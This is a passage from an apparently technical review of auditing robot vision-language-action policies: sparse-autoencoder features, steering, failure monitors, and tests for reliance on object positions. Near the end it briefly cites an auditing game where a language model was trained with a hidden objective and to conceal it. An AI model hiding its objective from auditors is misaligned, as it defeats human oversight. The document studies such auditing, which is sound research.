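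Three other studies of robot policies locate features only in time, or not at all. Jin and colleagues also trained their SAEs on separate tokens, but ranked features by how well their activations matched events in the arm's movement. For each recorded path, a program finds the fewest points whose connecting straight lines stay within a set distance of the path. It groups these points by camera view, robot position and progress through the task, and keeps the groups that recur in at least half of a task's episodes. A feature scores highly if its activation spikes or changes level at the points in these groups. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss an object slipping from the gripper if the arm's path stayed the same.

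In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) averaged OpenVLA's image tokens in each frame before training an SAE. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) labeled single neurons based on the network's weights, without an SAE. They also tested "temporal localization", which in their paper refers to early or late layers rather than moments in an episode.

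| Study | What the researchers analysed | Location in the image | Location in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swann and colleagues | Average of all tokens in a frame | None (one camera, in a side experiment) | Frame by frame |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Every token | Patches, for features named after objects | Frame by frame |
| Jin and colleagues | Every token, ranked by arm events | None | Around recurring arm events |
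| Rogers and colleagues | Average of the image tokens | None | Frame by frame, and intervals when activation rises |
| Häon and colleagues | Output weights of single neurons | None | None |

### The dispute about memorized features

If a feature is active only in one kitchen, the policy may have learned that kitchen rather than the task. Swann and colleagues therefore tried to measure the share of features that are this narrow. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, across many different episodes, and memorized if it responds to a particular episode, scene or narrow variant of a task.

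They labelled 30 features by hand, half of them general, and trained a classifier to label the rest. For LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, the log-odds that a feature is general are

−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active, and o is how many times it switches on per episode, averaged over those episodes. Its average peak strength is a, and r is the fraction of the episode it stays on each time. They fitted a second classifier for DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings from many places.

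| Policy and recordings | Features | General | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) | 99.6% |

These figures cover the backbone of π0.5 and the language model of OpenVLA. Swann and colleagues focus mainly on comparing the rows, and conclude that larger and more varied training data produces more general features. That is plausible, but the LIBERO and DROID rows come from different classifiers, which may account for part of the difference.

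Swann and colleagues also describe errors the classifier makes. One LIBERO feature is active only near the start of an episode, when the arm is in its home position, and it appears in 73% of episodes whatever the scene or task. The classifier labels it memorized because its values (o = 1, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127) give it only a 27% chance of being general. Even if it appeared in every episode, that chance would be only 37%, so the classifier can hardly recognise a general event that happens once per episode. In DROID, the classifier labelled as memorized a feature for grasping many kinds of lids in many scenes, because few episodes involve lids. Swann and colleagues conclude that they have probably undercounted general features.

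Ahmed and colleagues go further and argue that the finding depends on how the SAE was built. They say that averaging mixes the tokens and that nobody tested the hand-written names on other episodes. MIND chooses names by a fixed rule from a list drawn up in advance. A name must be true at least 90% of the time the feature is active, and the feature must be active at least 50 times. The name must then pass again on episodes not used to choose it, where the feature must fire in at least five episodes, with no more than half of its firings in any one. For OpenVLA, these new episodes included different starting positions and a tenth task that the SAE was not trained on.

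In OpenVLA, 15 to 31 features named for decisions and 13 to 28 named for states passed when tested at new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. Single neurons and an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. These results show that some OpenVLA features keep their meaning beyond the episodes used to name them.

It doesn't show that most features are general. Even at the upper end of both ranges, 59 named features would be only 0.4% of the SAE's 16,384, about the same as Swann and colleagues' share for OpenVLA. But the two percentages measure different things. A feature without a name in MIND may be memorized or may respond to something that wasn't on the list. The count also seems to leave out features named after objects at image patches.

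The new task is also a fairly mild test. Swann and colleagues point out that in two of the LIBERO task sets, all ten tasks share one basic scene. In those sets, a feature's name can still fit on the tenth task even if the feature depends on that scene. The policy had also trained on all ten tasks, although the SAE had not.

Testing whether averaging explains the disagreement would require training both kinds of SAE on the same layer, with the same number of features and the same naming rule. Ahmed and colleagues compared their SAE with neurons, random directions and raw activations, but not with an averaged SAE. Their SAE also had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions, whereas Swann and colleagues used as many features as dimensions for π0.5 and half as many for OpenVLA. The larger number of features could account for some of the extra names.

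An auditor can't judge a policy from either label alone, and has to change the scene to see how the policy behaves. If an object appears in only one training scene, its feature will look memorized even if the policy would recognise the object elsewhere. A feature for grasping can be active in every scene while the policy still reaches for the wrong object.

### Steering the robot with a feature

Swann and colleagues tested two of their general features by adding each feature's direction to every token while π0.5 controlled a simulated arm. The first is normally active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. Strengthening it made the robot approach the object and hover above it without picking it up in each of three tasks. The second is normally active while the robot carries an object. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in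 one case pushing the basket out of the way.

Both results match the features' names, but they are only demonstrations on a few tasks, with no success rates. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects. Because the tests changed every token, they cannot show that the robot responds to a feature at a particular place in the image.

They found that steering the backbone's last layer had no effect on movement. According to Jin and colleagues, this is because π0.5 discards that layer's final output after storing the information the action expert needs. Features in that output may be readable, but nothing later uses them. The published shares of memorized features include this layer, so some of the counted features cannot have influenced the robot through that output.

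The clamping results for OpenVLA are stronger because they include controls. Twelve of Ahmed and colleagues' fourteen motion features worked as named. With the feature fixed at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength, the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres further along the named axis after 20 steps. For the same twelve motions, clamping other features or a random direction never raised the share of matching steps by more than 8 percentage points. The other two features were both "move down", where the share rose from 34% to 68% in one set of tasks and from 35% to 54% in another. The tests used six to eight starting positions per set, on a task that the SAE had not been trained on.

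In π0.5, the same procedure moved the arm the wrong way. When the feature named "move in the +x direction" was active, the policy was about to move that way at least 90% of the time. Yet clamping this feature reduced the share of steps in the +x direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave a share of 48%. Other features were labeled −x but seldom matched that label. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped one of them, the share of +x steps rose to 100% and the robot failed every attempt at the task.

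If g is the gradient of the action with respect to the activations, adding a small amount ε of direction d changes the action by about ε g·d. Ahmed and colleagues found that g·d was negative for every direction they had selected for predicting the movement, including those from probes trained with the correct labels, so the SAE did not cause the negative sign.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the movement is 2u − v, and u and v are always equal in ordinary operation. The movement then always equals v, so an auditor who sees only v can predict it perfectly. But raising v alone by 1 reduces the movement by 1. The same problem occurs in CoinRun, where the wall lowers the value estimate because the coin has already raised it too much. Nobody has shown that π0.5 works exactly like this, but the example explains why a name based on prediction can correctly describe when a feature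 is active and still be wrong about what it does. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name still identifies the right quantity. An auditor should report the direction of the effect separately.

Jin and colleagues removed features instead of adding them. They set a feature's contribution to zero, kept the part of the activations that the SAE could not reproduce, and measured how often the robot still succeeded. The table gives the average success rate after removing one feature at a time.

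| Policy and layer | No change | Features linked to arm events | Features most active over the task | Random active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen by linking them to events mattered more than those chosen for being the most active. Three features accounted for nearly all the loss. In the action expert, any highly ranked feature was enough to make the robot fail, so the ranking provided little information about individual events. Features chosen for one task harmed other tasks about equally, which suggests they contribute to general arm control.

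The small effect in the backbone matters more to an auditor interested in objects, because the backbone holds the image patches. Several features may carry the same information, as with the buzzsaws in CoinRun, so removing one may change little even if π0.5 uses its cameras. A negative result for a suspicious object's feature in this backbone is therefore weak evidence that the object doesn't matter.

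The SAE can also lose information the robot needs. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations at layer 16 with the SAE's reconstruction, which captured 99.9% of their variation, and the success rate fell from 68% to zero. When they did the same at layer 31, it fell to 35%, while π0.5 kept at least 95% at every layer they tested. They suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's action tokens into neighbouring values and that the mistakes accumulate. Another possible reason is that a few tokens have much longer vectors than the rest, as Ahmed and colleagues noticed, so an SAE that reproduces those well can capture most of the variation while getting the other tokens wrong. An auditor should therefore also test how well the robot performs with the reconstruction in place.

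A robot can also move differently without its success rate changing. When Jin and colleagues amplified one action-expert feature by 50%, the arm lifted a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 20 trials. Another feature added 6.1 centimetres to the lift over 30 successful trials, even though they had picked it at random. When a real robot was told to approach red or yellow chips, scaling some features changed how close the arm came to the right colour but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

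Häon and colleagues avoided training an SAE by using the neurons in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. Its output is

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) w_i

where f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i and w_i is a fixed vector. Since w_i lies in the same space as the model's final output, we can calculate which words it would make more likely. One neuron in the model from which π0 was built favours "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys", for example. The researchers grouped neurons whose words suggested "fast", "slow", "up" or similar ideas and fixed their activations at a chosen value.

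In simulation, the "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's arm move 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. On a real arm running π0-FAST, another version of π0, the "low" intervention gave the lowest lifts and the "slow" intervention gave the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" interventions differed little from no intervention. The developers had included both high and low, or fast and slow, movements in the training recordings, so the interventions may have selected between behaviours the policy had already learned. The method finds the neurons without recordings, but it doesn't show what in the camera image would activate them.

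These results are consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' failure to name a single OpenVLA neuron, because Häon and colleagues named neurons by the words the neurons make more likely, while Ahmed and colleagues tried to name them by the events during which they are active. A neuron can push the arm to move faster and still be active at times when the arm is not about to speed up.

### Detecting a failure and explaining it

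Named features might also warn an operator that a robot is failing and indicate why. For every named feature, MIND records whether it is on, what share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames it was on, and how often it switched during the last 16. Its basic version combines these numbers, z_j, in a weighted sum and raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. The score's distance from the average for successful frames divides exactly into contributions:

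s − s̄ = Σ_j w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

The features with the largest contributions then serve as the explanation.

The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. On π0.5 in simulation, the named features scored 0.991 and a "dense" monitor that used all the activations scored 0.988. With 77 failures and 88 successes, that is a tie, as Ahmed and colleagues say. The named features caught 99% of the failures and the dense monitor caught 95%, a difference of about three episodes. The named features raised false alarms in 3% of successful episodes, compared with 6% for the dense monitor, a difference of two or three episodes. The named features' result came from a version that uses decision trees to combine the numbers, so the exact division above doesn't apply to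 it.

An auditor therefore gains mainly readability, with no apparent loss of accuracy. The median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun, so the alarms typically detected failures promptly rather than predicting them.

Rogers and colleagues tried to warn of failure earlier, while the robot could still recover. They saved the simulator's state at points during 51 failed OpenVLA episodes and ran the policy four more times from each point, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the first saved state from which all four runs failed, as did all runs from every later state. The table shows the results at three alarm thresholds.

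| Alarm threshold | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the SAE features had an AUROC of 0.71. Some of this probably comes from recognising the task. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at putting a book in a caddy but only 12% at putting two moka pots on a stove. Ranking all 500 episodes only by their task's success rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. The two figures cover different sets of episodes, so they are not exactly comparable. A fair test of early warning would compare failures and successes within the same task.

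The same concern applies to individual features. Rogers and colleagues looked at the 30 episodes in which each feature was most active, and for four features, 29 of the 30 were failures. For three of those four, all 30 episodes came from the moka-pot task, where 30 episodes chosen at random would include about 26 failures. Since they searched 2,048 features, finding a few with 29 is not surprising. The fourth feature is more interesting because its episodes came from four tasks. In the moka-pot task, it became active when the gripper reached a pot and stayed there without moving the pot to the stove.

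That feature was also active when the robot held a mug near an open microwave, so its meaning changed with the task. Rogers and colleagues treat such features as markers of success or failure, not as causes. They had a vision-language model describe what was happening when each feature became active, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the feature's activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features, though one description did worse than chance.

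MIND's explanations have a similar weakness. A language model turns the record of named features into a short note, and on OpenVLA 85% to 89% of its answers to questions about an episode matched the record. But it identified the same type of failure as the simulator in only 15 of 48 cases. A fixed rule applied to the same record was right in 16, so a better language model would probably not help much. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to missing concepts, since the list of names lacked some of the stages needed to tell one failure from another.

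Detection was also weak on a real robot. The arm failed 11 of 19 attempts at the stove task and 14 of 22 at stacking cups. The main monitor's AUROC was 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, and the dense monitor's was 0.74 and 0.61. The uncertainty ranges all included chance. The best of several versions planned in advance reached 0.84 and 0.70, but choosing the best after seeing the results overstates how well it would do on new attempts. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the operator stopped a failing arm after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. All the cup failures also came from one arrangement of the objects, so a monitor could have scored well on that task by recognising the arrangement.

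## Checking whether a robot policy depends on the wrong object or place

A robot that has learned to act on the wrong object or place may work perfectly until the scene changes. Researchers have mostly found this fault by changing the scene, and have looked inside the policy afterwards.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that a policy that learns by copying an expert can perform worse when it receives more information. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a car with a dashboard lamp that lights when the driver brakes. If the training recordings show the dashboard, a policy can predict braking from the lamp and ignore pedestrians. When that policy drives, it fails to brake because it relies on a lamp that lights only once the car is braking. A policy that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn when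 to brake from the road.

To find out which cue should control the action, de Haan and colleagues let the policy act in the environment or asked the expert for more advice. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses records of human experts' gaze to make training favour the parts of the image they looked at.

Robot recordings can fail to separate an object from its location in the same way. If the basket stood in one spot in every demonstration, going to the basket and going to that spot would produce the same movements. Xing and colleagues attribute this problem to developers building large robot datasets from smaller ones that each have little variety and differ greatly from one another. Suppose one laboratory records only red cups from the left and another only blue bowls from the right. Adding a few recordings of blue bowls from the left would separate colour from viewpoint, but adding more of the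 existing kinds would not. An auditor with access to the training data can look for such missing combinations before running the robot.

### How much success each change costs

The standard LIBERO tests rarely move an object away from its usual place. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that these tests use the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training recordings, and that the objects' positions differ too little to notice. A policy that had memorised its movements could therefore score above 90%.

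*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The policies succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of the original tests, and the table shows how many percentage points their success rates fell after the changes.

| Change | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera moved | 62 | 19 | 91 |
| Robot starts in another pose | 60 | 45 | 88 |
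| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Objects added or moved | 30 | 15 | 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 | 72 |
| Instruction reworded | 25 | 14 | 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 | 65 |

Four of the ten policies are versions of OpenVLA, so the averages describe fewer independent designs than they seem to.

Moving the camera reduced success the most, but this doesn't show that the policies depended on the wrong object. A policy might locate the basket in the image and still move the arm to the wrong place, because it learned to convert image positions into arm positions for one camera angle. A second camera on the wrist helps. With the outside camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of trials with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it.

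The figure for objects added or moved combines two changes, which Fei and colleagues also tested separately. They found that extra objects made little difference to five of the policies, while moving the target sharply reduced success. They conclude that the policies had learned where the targets usually were rather than what they were.

The small loss from rewording the instruction may only mean that the policy ignores the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks, the object suite, hardly changed. When they instead named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

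But the same policy does use the instruction when the scene leaves the task unclear. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang also tried blank instructions. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of trials on the object suite, where the scene gives strong clues to the task, but in only 12% on the goal suite, where several tasks share one scene. An auditor should therefore test instructions in scenes that allow more than one task.

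Zhou and colleagues told the robot to put a bottle of salad dressing in the basket, then replaced the bottle with a can of soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle and put nothing in its place, the robot closed its gripper on air. Like the mouse in a maze without cheese, a robot with no target may go to the most likely place, so these results are weak evidence that it would ignore the bottle if the bottle were somewhere else.

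Moving the bottle while keeping it visible is a better test, and the gripper again headed for the old position. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units away.

Newer policies do better on such tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated a policy on 10,030 of Fei and colleagues' altered scenes without training it on them. The policy succeeded in 80.0% of these scenes, compared with 96.75% on standard LIBERO. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its policy on Fei and colleagues' benchmark, 2.1 points above π0.5, though camera changes and large rearrangements remained difficult.

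In these results, π0.5 scored about 86% on one benchmark, but it scored no more than 38% on any suite when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. The two tests may have used differently trained copies of the model, but an average over seven kinds of change can also hide a failure on one of them. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) therefore reports each kind of change separately, with 200 episodes per change in each suite. At that sample size, a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

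### Changing one region of the camera image

To find out whether a policy depends on a particular irrelevant object, an auditor can edit that object's part of the image and compare the planned movements. Covering part of an image can reveal what a feature depends on, and the same test works for an action. Let a(I, z) be the movement the policy plans from images I and random starting numbers z, and let I_R be the same images with region R edited. The effect of the region is

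S(R) = average over z of ‖a(I_R, z) − a(I, z)‖

The two runs must have the same instruction, robot position and z, the random numbers from which policies such as π0.5 build each movement. When Grant and colleagues changed only z in one check, the action changed by 2.18 in one draw and 3.73 in another, although its size was only 1.03. They had fixed some of the network's activations, which prevented it from correcting for the noise as it normally would. Even so, an auditor who compares runs with different z could mistake noise for the effect of an object.

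The auditor should measure the effect in centimetres where possible. π0.5 plans 50 small displacements at a time, which add up to the planned change in the hand's position. If painting over a mug at the edge of the table moves the planned position by 3 centimetres, and painting over an equal area of bare table moves it by 0.5, the policy is sensitive to the mug. The auditor should then remove the mug and run whole episodes, because the robot may correct a small error as it approaches the target.

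The auditor should remove the object from every camera's view. As in tests of a feature, filling the area with realistic background (inpainting) is better than masking it in black. Moving the object instead keeps everything in the scene and tests whether the object's position matters.

When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera image, policies failed almost completely. When they blacked out only the outside camera, three policies that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials. Such a policy can finish the task without seeing most of the table, so if masking an object in one camera's image has little effect, that doesn't show that the policy ignores the object.

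Grant and colleagues masked one cell of a grid over the workspace for ACT, a policy that takes no instructions. Its success rate fell from 100% to 10% at passing a cube between two arms and from 78% to 20% at an insertion task. Most of the action in both tasks took place in that cell, so a sound policy should also fail when it is masked. An audit for spurious reliance also needs to mask cells where nothing relevant happens.

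*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) uses region edits to help the robot while it works. The system, BYOVLA, identifies parts of the image that are irrelevant to the task but affect the policy, then alters them as little as possible before the policy acts. On real robots, distracting objects and backgrounds had reduced success by up to 40%. With BYOVLA, the policies did nearly as well as without distractions.

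An auditor could use the first half of this system to list suspect regions, but would need a way to decide which regions are irrelevant. If the basket is classed as relevant, the list won't show that the policy depends on the basket's usual location. Editing the images during deployment could also hide a dependence that returns when the editor misses an object.

Attention maps can also help choose regions to test. They show how much weight a token gives each image patch, but not whether the patch affects the action. In the attention formula given earlier, patch q adds a_pq M x_q to the token at p. A patch with a large weight a_pq adds little if M x_q is small, and several large contributions can cancel.

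Attention knockout tests the effect by rerunning the policy with chosen tokens blocked from drawing on others. According to Grant and colleagues, VLA-Trace, a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, used this method on π0.5 and OpenVLA and found that the policies connected their actions to the visible scene but had trouble following detailed instructions. To test one object, the auditor would block its patches and compare the result with that of blocking the same number of patches elsewhere. Other patches may already contain information about the object, so the auditor should also remove the object from the scene.

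### Replaying one task's activations in another scene

Grant and colleagues used a policy's activations to investigate why robots fail when objects move. They recorded the activations while the policy successfully carried out one task, then injected them while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. They reasoned that if the activations represented an idea such as "pick up the cup", the robot should apply it to the new scene, but if they represented a path to fixed coordinates, the robot should repeat the first task's movement.

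In π0.5, they replaced the activations at all 50 action positions in the last two layers of the action expert. To classify the result, they compared each injected action with the actions from the two original tasks:

Δ = cos(injected, first task) − cos(injected, second task)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way, so a positive Δ means the robot was moving more like it had in the first task. Values between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties. The table shows how often each policy followed the first task.

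| Policy | Episodes | Completed the second task | Followed the first task, without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

The last figure for GR00T comes from 180 of its episodes and compares the hand's velocity instead of its commands. For X-VLA, 60% of the steps were ties, so the 99.8% applies only to the other 40%.

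The content of the recorded activations matters. When Grant and colleagues instead injected random directions of the same size into π0.5, only 22% of 50 episodes followed the first task. They therefore ruled out the possibility that any strong disturbance makes the policy fall back on a familiar movement.

They conclude that the policy had learned movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it replaces everything that the policy's output depends on except the random starting numbers. Nothing in the new scene can then affect the movement. Grant and colleagues give the result themselves:

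final movement = recorded movement + (new starting noise − recorded starting noise)

When someone replays the policy's final activations with the same noise, the robot repeats the recorded movement exactly. This would also happen with a policy that had found the cup by sight and calculated a path to it. The replay shows which movement these activations produce, but not whether the policy originally chose that movement from the cup's appearance, its location or a memorised routine.

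Injecting at partial strength doesn't remove the problem. When half of each injected layer's output came from the recording and half from the new scene, 34 of 35 episodes followed the first task. When a quarter came from the recording, only 4 did. But the mixing happened in two consecutive layers, so if the last layer mostly passes on what it receives, the new scene's share of the final activations is (1 − α)², where α is the recording's share at each layer. That is about 56% at α = 0.25 and 25% at α = 0.5, so the behaviour switches roughly where we would expect from simple mixing.

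The injection may have affected SmolVLA less because the intervention was less complete. It changed only part of each layer and left the main stream of activations in place, so the new scene could still influence the result. Grant and colleagues instead attribute the lower rate to the way SmolVLA's layers alternate between using information from the images and from the planned actions.

They also tried the injection on a real arm running π0.5. The arm followed the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without injection, and injecting random directions produced the task once in 48 trials. They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on air or picked up whatever was there.

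When Grant and colleagues gave the arm the original instruction without injecting anything, it reached the moved object. This suggests that the policy normally follows the object, at least over that distance. The injected activations sent the arm to the old coordinates because they had been recorded with the object there. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates might be relative to other things in the scene instead of fixed in the workspace, and suggest moving the whole simulated world to find out.

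In another experiment in the same study, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words, then added one direction to the activations at those words in an early layer of the backbone. The later layers still had to calculate the movement from the current camera images. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction and 139 of 150 for the true instruction. The scene stayed the same in this test. Repeating it with the target moved would show whether the added direction selects an object or a place.

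The results for blank instructions in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* have changed between versions. An early version, which covered three policies, claimed that blank instructions gave normal success rates. A later version reported 0% success for π0.5 on every suite, and the latest reports 5.8% to 56.6%. The 99.6% figure is the same in the last two versions, and the tests on a real arm appear only in the latest. An auditor who cites the study for how much robots use instructions should therefore say which version.

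### Which objects the robot disturbs

A robot can finish its task and still push other objects around on the way. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, measured how far the other objects in the scene moved:

wrong-object motion = (1/n) Σ_i ‖final position of object i − starting position of object i‖

where the sum runs over the n objects that the task did not involve. They compared ordinary VLA policies with world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. Some of these make predictions while acting, and others only during training.

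| Policy | Predicts the future | Success on LIBERO | Wrong-object motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | While acting | 98.0% | 0.011 |
| LingBot-VA | While acting | 98.0% | 0.157 |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| FastWAM | In training only | 95.3% | 0.212 |
| π0.5 | No | 96.6% | 0.211 |
| X-VLA | No | 95.8% | 0.220 |
| π0 | No | 66.9% | 0.225 |

VLA-JEPA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often, but π0.5 moved the wrong objects seven times as far. An auditor who recorded only success would miss this difference. Mai and colleagues suggest that predicting the future while acting helps a robot handle the right object. The table only partly supports this, because VLA-JEPA, which makes no predictions during use, did better than LingBot-VA. LingBot-VA was also tested only on the suite with the longest tasks.

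If the distances are in metres, the wrong objects moved 21 centimetres on average under π0.5, which seems like a lot for a policy that succeeds 96.6% of the time. An auditor using this measure should check which objects the program counts as wrong, particularly in tasks that require moving two things. Moving the wrong object also doesn't prove that the policy was aiming for it, since the arm may have brushed against it by accident.

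Mai and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the policies and labelled features as memorized, reactive or predictive. One of their measures compares a feature's direction with the activations a few steps later. They found the clearest predictive features in policies that first predict the future scene and then choose an action. These labels don't identify which object a feature responds to, so they can't explain why a particular robot moved the wrong object.

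### Did the internal evidence come first?

In these studies, researchers usually knew that a policy failed before anyone offered an explanation based on its internals. Two 2025 studies, one by Fei and colleagues and one by Zhou and colleagues, found that policies failed when objects moved. Grant and colleagues cite both and set out to explain those failures. Mai and colleagues studied behaviour and features in the same project but did not use the features to predict which objects a robot would disturb.

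BYOVLA comes closest to giving a warning, because it looks for sensitive regions before the robot acts. But it was developed in response to a known weakness, and it can't identify which feature is responsible.

Researchers also disagree about why π0.5 fails when objects move. According to Grant and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw this failure on a real robot and blamed changes in the visual encoder during further training. Grant and colleagues reply that the policy still represents the scene well enough, because their probes are over 99% accurate, and that the fault lies later. But their figure for π0.5 is the accuracy of classifying the instruction, which is little evidence of whether the network represents a moved object's position. Probes for the object's position, tested on scenes where it had moved, would be more relevant.

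### A basket moved five centimetres

Grant and colleagues open their study with a robot that puts a can of soup in a basket. When they move the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot drops the soup off the table. The robot might be aiming inaccurately for the basket, aiming for the basket's old position, repeating a memorised movement, or choosing where to drop the can based on where other objects are.

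To distinguish these explanations, an auditor should record both where the gripper opens and whether the soup lands in the basket. Let d be the distance the basket moves and r the distance the release point moves in the same direction. The ratio k = r/d is 1 if the robot follows the basket perfectly and 0 if moving the basket has no effect on where the robot releases the soup.

Success rate alone can be misleading because a robot may follow most of an object's movement and still fail. In Grant and colleagues' real-arm tests, an error of about one centimetre was enough to spoil a grasp. With k = 0.9, moving the object 10 centimetres would leave the gripper one centimetre short, and the success rate might fall almost to zero. But a wide basket might still catch the soup after a five-centimetre move, even if the robot ignored the move.

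If k is close to 0, moving the basket alone doesn't show whether the robot is aiming for a place or repeating a movement. To find out, the auditor can shift the arm five centimetres to the left after it picks up the soup. A robot aiming for a place should correct for the shift, while one repeating the same sequence of displacements should release the soup five centimetres too far left. Since π0.5 plans 50 steps at a time, the auditor should make the shift just before the policy plans again.

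The table shows where the release point should move under each explanation.

| Change | Follows the basket | Goes to a fixed place | Repeats a movement | Judges from other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket moves 5 cm left | 5 cm left | No change | No change | No change |
| Arm shifts 5 cm left while holding the soup | No change | No change | 5 cm left | No change |
| Other objects move 5 cm left | No change | No change | No change | 5 cm left |

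In the last test, the basket and the soup stay where they were. A real policy may combine several of these strategies and give results in between. The auditor should therefore try several distances in both directions, starting with moves small enough for a sound policy to handle.

The test does not need many trials. If the release point normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, 20 trials before the change and 20 after give the difference between the two averages to within about 0.6 centimetres either way. That is accurate enough to distinguish a shift of 5 centimetres from none, but it is not accurate enough to distinguish a k of 0.9 from a k of 1.

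Features become useful once these tests have shown what the robot does. If the robot ignores a moved basket, the auditor can check whether π0.5's basket feature responds at the basket's new location. As with the moved coin in CoinRun, this helps distinguish a failure to detect the object from a failure to use what the network detected. The auditor should also look for other basket features before concluding that the visual encoder failed to detect the basket.

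## Carrying an audit through to a verdict, and testing the audit itself

The basket test begins with a robot that has already failed, but an auditor often begins with one that works. In an invented example, a warehouse robot uses a camera and a written instruction to drive up to a parcel and lift it. In training, the parcel nearly always stood on a yellow square painted on the floor, so the robot may have learned to drive to the square.

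The audit has six steps: list what coincided in training, look for features, attribute the action to them, change them inside the network, test the robot with the parcel moved off the square, and report. Some results settle the verdict, and the auditor can stop there. For example, a robot that keeps driving to the empty square has failed, regardless of its features. Other results only narrow the possible explanations. The test with the moved parcel comes fifth because the earlier steps help to design it, but if moving a parcel takes ten minutes, the auditor should try it on the first day.

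### What coincided in training

Suppose the parcel stood on the square in 3,988 of the developer's 4,000 training recordings. In the other 12, or 0.3%, it stood elsewhere and an empty square was in view. A robot that always drove to the square would have gone to the wrong place in only those 12. The auditor should list other coincidences in the same way, such as a lamp above the square or a rack behind it.

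This step requires access to the training data, which can decide whether an audit succeeds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a game in which Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and trained it not to reveal that objective. Several auditing teams found the objective, but the team without access to the training data did not. This was a single game with a few teams, so it doesn't show how much the data usually helps.

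The audit can end here without a verdict for two reasons. First, the auditor may be unable to create a scene that separates the parcel from the square. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy for goal misgeneralization needs such scenes before deployment. Second, the developer may be unable to say what the robot should do when the two are apart. If the warehouse's rule is that only parcels on the square are ready for collection, the robot is right to ignore a parcel elsewhere.

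If the parcel and the square had instead appeared apart in a thousand recorded scenes, and the robot had succeeded in those scenes, the auditor could rank the square lower among the possible explanations, but this would only narrow the audit, not complete it.

### Searching thousands of features

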